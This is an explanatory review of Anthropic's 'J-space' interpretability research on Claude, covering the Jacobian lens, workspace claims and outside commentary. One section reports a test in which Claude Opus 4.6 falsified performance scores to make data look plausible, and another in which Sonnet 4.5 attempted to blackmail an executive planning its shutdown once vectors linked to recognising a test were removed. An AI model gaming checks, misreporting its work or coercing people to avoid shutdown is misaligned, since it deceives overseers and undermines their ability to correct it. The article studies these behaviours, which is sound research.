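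The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. If h(ℓ, t) is the total at layer ℓ and position t, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in it alters the final total at that position and later ones. They average the result over 1,000 texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all texts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm( J(ℓ) h ) )

Here norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that an activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For example, a pattern that raises the score of "spider" by 2 in nearly every text has an average effect of about 2, while one that raises it by 6 in only one of the 1,000 texts has an average effect of 0.006.

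This gives every token a direction of its own in each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c at or above 0 and k usually at most 25

The J-space is the set of activations with exactly this form. The researchers split any other activation into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. They call the choice of k somewhat arbitrary. The J-space part explains at most 10 percentage points more of the variation in Claude's activations than the same number of random directions would.

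### Reporting a thought and holding one in mind

The researchers tested five properties, beginning with verbal report. They asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens listed "Soccer". When they replaced the activation's "Soccer" component with an equally large "Rugby" component, Claude answered "Rugby". In another test, they added the vector for a word such as "lightning" while Claude read a question asking whether someone had injected a thought into it. Claude named the right word in most trials.

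To test whether the J-space matters more than other information about the same concept, they also made concept vectors without the lens. They recorded Claude's activations after requests such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6–7% of the variance in a typical concept vector lay in the J-space. They then rescaled both parts to the same size and swapped each separately. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among Claude's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

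Some of this follows from the method. The J-lens finds directions that make Claude write particular words, so a concept vector without those directions should be bad at making Claude write the corresponding word. Gurnee and colleagues say they expected a link with report. The other four properties are more informative because nobody built them into the lens.

To test directed modulation, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens listed "orange". When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens listed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Such words appeared most often when the researchers told Claude to think about the subject, less often when they told it to ignore the subject, and almost never when they gave no instruction.

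However, simply mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. The citrus result might therefore reflect an association with the prompt rather than control. The arithmetic is better evidence of control, because the prompt contains neither nine nor seven.

### Reasoning with an unstated fact

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't mention spiders, but the lens shows "spider" in Claude's middle layers. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 such prompts, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% on Haiku 4.5.

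The "spider" vector might have worked only because it contains some of the vector for "8". In that case, swapping the animal and swapping the number should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the intermediate fact (here, the animal) took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that Claude identifies the animal before it works out the number.

The researchers also made vectors for the unstated facts without using the lens. The J-space part typically explained 10–15% of such a vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed. These results are good evidence for a content claim about these directions, and the difference in depth supports part of an algorithm claim.

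There is also new evidence about rhymes. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens listed "fight" at the start of the next line, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so this example meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of backward planning. This evidence comes from a different method and a newer Claude than the evidence from the "rabbit" couplet, but from the same company.

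The fourth property, flexible generalisation, requires a single representation to be useful for many purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the ones for China. But across 16 kinds of question, ordinary swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and swaps of double strength in 101. Swaps succeeded most often for countries and least often for number words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the France example without these success rates.

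### Tasks that don't need the J-space

If the J-space is a workspace, Claude should be able to do routine tasks without it. To test this fifth property, selectivity, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They found the same pattern in eight passages. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so one can't tell from the list of words alone which tasks use them.

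Line lengths gave a similar result. Claude can break lines at about the right length without any numbers appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't move the line breaks.

They then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position in a range of layers, except those for words Claude was already likely to write next. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. Scores hardly changed on multiple-choice exams or on tasks that involved judging sentiment or finding answers in a text. Anthropic's summary describes this as deleting the J-space "entirely", although about 25 vectors are typically active at once.

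Gurnee and colleagues' interpretation is less secure than their measurements. They suggest that an automatic task, for a language model, could mean one that doesn't need the J-space. Under that definition, no experiment could show that an automatic task needs it. The results also don't quite fit the everyday meaning of "automatic". The ablation badly damaged performance on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, although the researchers elsewhere count recalling a single fact as automatic.

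Most of the results could be explained about as well by the ablation making it harder for Claude to produce words that the prompt doesn't supply. The tasks Claude could still do well mostly require it to choose an option or copy words from a text. Those it did worse on, such as translation, summaries and sonnets, require it to come up with other words. Removing directions that promote words could be expected to have this effect, and the exception for likely next words doesn't protect words that Claude will write later. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the ablation did much less harm on maths problems when Claude wrote out its working, which requires more words.

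### Words read as thoughts

People choose the labels for features in attribution graphs. The J-lens instead takes words from the model's vocabulary by a fixed procedure. This gives interpreters less freedom to choose a flattering label, but they still have to decide what a list of words means.

In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system. The lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit. Gurnee and colleagues say that "realistic" likely indicates an intention to make the data look plausible, and Anthropic describes the lens as revealing the model's intentions. But the lens produced only the word, which might just describe the kind of number the model needed.

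In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional", and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the vectors for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

In one of the invited responses, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind notes that the intervention may only have stopped Claude from writing words such as "test", which would affect whatever it wrote next. The intervention caused the change in behaviour either way, but the change is weaker evidence that Claude had been holding back because it silently recognised the test.

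### A description that changed under review

Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They based their commentary on several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June 2026. The report was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions, and they marked the passages about results that arrived after their first draft.

Their first draft objected that nobody had shown ignition in Claude. They proposed varying the strength of a stimulus and checking whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. The published report includes a related experiment, in which the researchers blended the input vectors for two countries:

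input = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

They did this in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", raising α from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from B towards A as α rose. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. The jump isn't unique to the supposed workspace, because it also appears in the activation as a whole, though it develops somewhat sooner in the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache kept their heading that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

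Dehaene and Naccache also objected that 25 active concepts seemed too many, since people can usually keep only three or four items in mind. In later experiments, Claude read long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared somewhere in the middle layers at any one time, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared, including words that Claude hadn't reached yet. Dehaene and Naccache now think the J-space contains a small number of coherent ideas.

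Much of this exchange resembles what Latour and Woolgar described. The two sides discussed which experiments to run and what should count as one item, and the description moved closer to the theory. The capacity of the J-space could plausibly be put at one or two, six, 25 or 80 items, and nobody had said in advance which number would count against calling it a workspace.

But the two sides couldn't decide the results by discussion. If the activation had moved smoothly from one country to the other in every layer, the objection about ignition would have been stronger. The reviewers' questions therefore made the claim easier to test, even though the same conversation helped settle the wording.

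The review was only partly independent. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory, and Anthropic ran all the experiments on Claude. Dehaene also acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of the commentary.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study AI consciousness, separate three claims that a reader might take from the word "workspace":

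- *Privileged set.* Some representations are available for report, control and flexible reasoning.
- *Privileged stream.* These representations also form a unified whole, for example because shared mechanisms determine what enters it and what it affects.
- *Workspace.* The stream also has the structure that the theory describes, including specialised modules that all receive its contents.

Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a privileged set of representations. They also see signs of a stream but aren't convinced, because Claude might use some representations for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through separate mechanisms. The J-lens would still find both, since both affect later words.

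The evidence of broadcasting doesn't rule this out. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. They also found attention heads that copy these vectors especially well. Ablating those heads reduced the rate at which Claude reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads did not. Butlin and colleagues reply that a method that selects influential directions should be expected to find ones with wide effects. They add that the heads' scores are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space.

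They also doubt that the J-space has the right boundaries. It has separate vectors for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", but it may have none for an idea that takes several tokens to write. Gurnee and colleagues agree that the lens is only an approximation, and say they haven't shown that the rest of Claude consists of separate modules. Butlin and colleagues accept the term "global workspace" despite these gaps, although by their own analysis the best-supported claim is the one that depends least on the term.

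### What happened on other models

Nanda repeated some of the experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They worked from an advance draft and computed their lens from only 25 short texts, because Gurnee and colleagues had found that ten work almost as well as 1,000.

| Test | Claude, according to Gurnee and colleagues | Qwen 3.6 27B, according to Nanda |
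|---|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | The new item reached the top five in 88% of trials | A weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind | The concept often appeared in the lens | Moderate success |
| Swapping an English word behind an answer in another language | Changed a Chinese answer to match | Replicated |
| Swapping an unstated fact | Changed 70% of answers on Sonnet 4.5 | A weak effect, and swapping the answer itself always worked better |
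| Swapping a planned rhyme | Changed the rhyme and the word before it | Not replicated |
| Steps of a sum | Appeared in the right order on Opus 4.5 | Not replicated |

Nanda concludes that he has replicated the core claims, which is a generous summary of these results. He finds the interventions on unstated facts, rhymes and sums the most convincing part of the case, but these tests failed or gave ambiguous results on Qwen, so his confidence in them depends largely on Anthropic's own measurements. He also doesn't report any test of selectivity, which distinguishes a workspace from a general store of information.

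The failures don't refute the results for Claude. Nanda suggests his team may have made mistakes or Qwen may be less capable. The questions about unstated facts may also have been too easy. If Qwen represents France and Paris in similar ways, swapping the country partly swaps the capital too.

His team also found something that Gurnee and colleagues hadn't described. When Qwen read puns, poems and other ambiguous text, the lens often listed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean". Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise, for example, that "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" is a pun. Removing the tokens' directions had little effect, so their role is uncertain. But outsiders can evidently use the lens to form hypotheses of their own.

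*J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, gives a smaller example from Google's Gemma 3 4B. With a similar prompt about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens listed "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This supports the claim that the J-lens can find an unstated fact earlier, but doesn't test whether Gemma uses that fact.

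### Hoel's objection

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that the approach is close to circular. Researchers usually test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions with what people report. The J-lens measures how strongly an activation disposes the model to report something. If a theory identifies consciousness with reportable information, its predictions and the reports used to test them come from the same source, so they always match. Hoel calls this "strict dependency".

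He argues that most of the other properties also come with reportability. On this view, ignition is only the point at which the model settles on an interpretation, and broadcasting only means that later layers use reportable information more. He also notes that Gurnee and colleagues exclude the last few layers, where the lens matches the output best. They concede that this boundary was "somewhat post-hoc".

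Hoel's argument is strong against using the J-space to detect consciousness, but weaker against the claims about Claude's mechanism. A model could keep its intermediate results in a form unrelated to words and translate only the final answer, in which case swapping "spider" for "ant" would have done nothing. Nanda's failure to find the steps of a sum in Qwen shows that such tests can come out negative.

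In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens vectors fall into three blocks of layers, and the similarities between words change little within each block. Gurnee and colleagues treat the middle block as the workspace. Hoel also objects that these three sharp blocks don't appear in plots for a range of open models. He reproduces the plots from someone at the AI company Prime Intellect, who apparently used Anthropic's code, and warns that the analysis is neither his own nor an exact replication.

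Nanda saw a similar difference in Qwen, where he counted four or five bands that were less distinct. Gurnee and colleagues had noted that the change is more gradual in some models and that showing only 25 layers exaggerates its sharpness. The sharp division therefore doesn't seem to be a general feature of language models, although the paper's title refers to "Language Models" without qualification. But a model without sharp blocks might still reuse intermediate results, which the plots don't test.

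### Architecture and consciousness

The outside commentators accept many of the same experimental results but draw different conclusions about consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache believe that information only has to enter a workspace to become conscious, so they think Claude has many of the ingredients, though it lacks a body, lasting memories of events and activity that continues without input. Butlin and colleagues think the results modestly increase the chance that Claude has experiences, but they remain very uncertain, partly because experience might require living cells. Nanda says the paper hardly changed his view, and Hoel thinks it proves little about consciousness. Anthropic says the results don't show whether Claude feels anything.

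More swaps in the J-space wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about which theory of consciousness is right. An experiment on Claude's descriptions of experience doesn't settle it either. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-lens vectors, Claude used flatter, more mechanical language to describe both its own processing and a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The vectors therefore contribute to writing about experience, whether the subject is Claude or a person.

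### The finding without the word "workspace"

In neutral terms, some directions in Claude's activations make particular words more likely later on. They account for a small part of the activity but have a large effect on answers that depend on an unstated fact. Swapping one direction for another often changes several kinds of answer to match the new one, but usually has little effect on how Claude continues a text.

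This version leaves out the specialised modules, the competition for limited space and the unified stream, which have the weakest support. It also removes the suggestion of consciousness. Nanda's "working memory" would be a more modest label, though it also comes from psychology.

Global workspace theory also suggested experiments. According to Dehaene and Naccache, people can unconsciously learn that one signal predicts another if the two overlap in time, but not if a second or two separates them. Lindsey proposed an equivalent test for Claude, using lists that always end with "river" when they start with "violin". In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made Claude worse at predicting "river" when many other words came between the two, but not when "river" came immediately after "violin".
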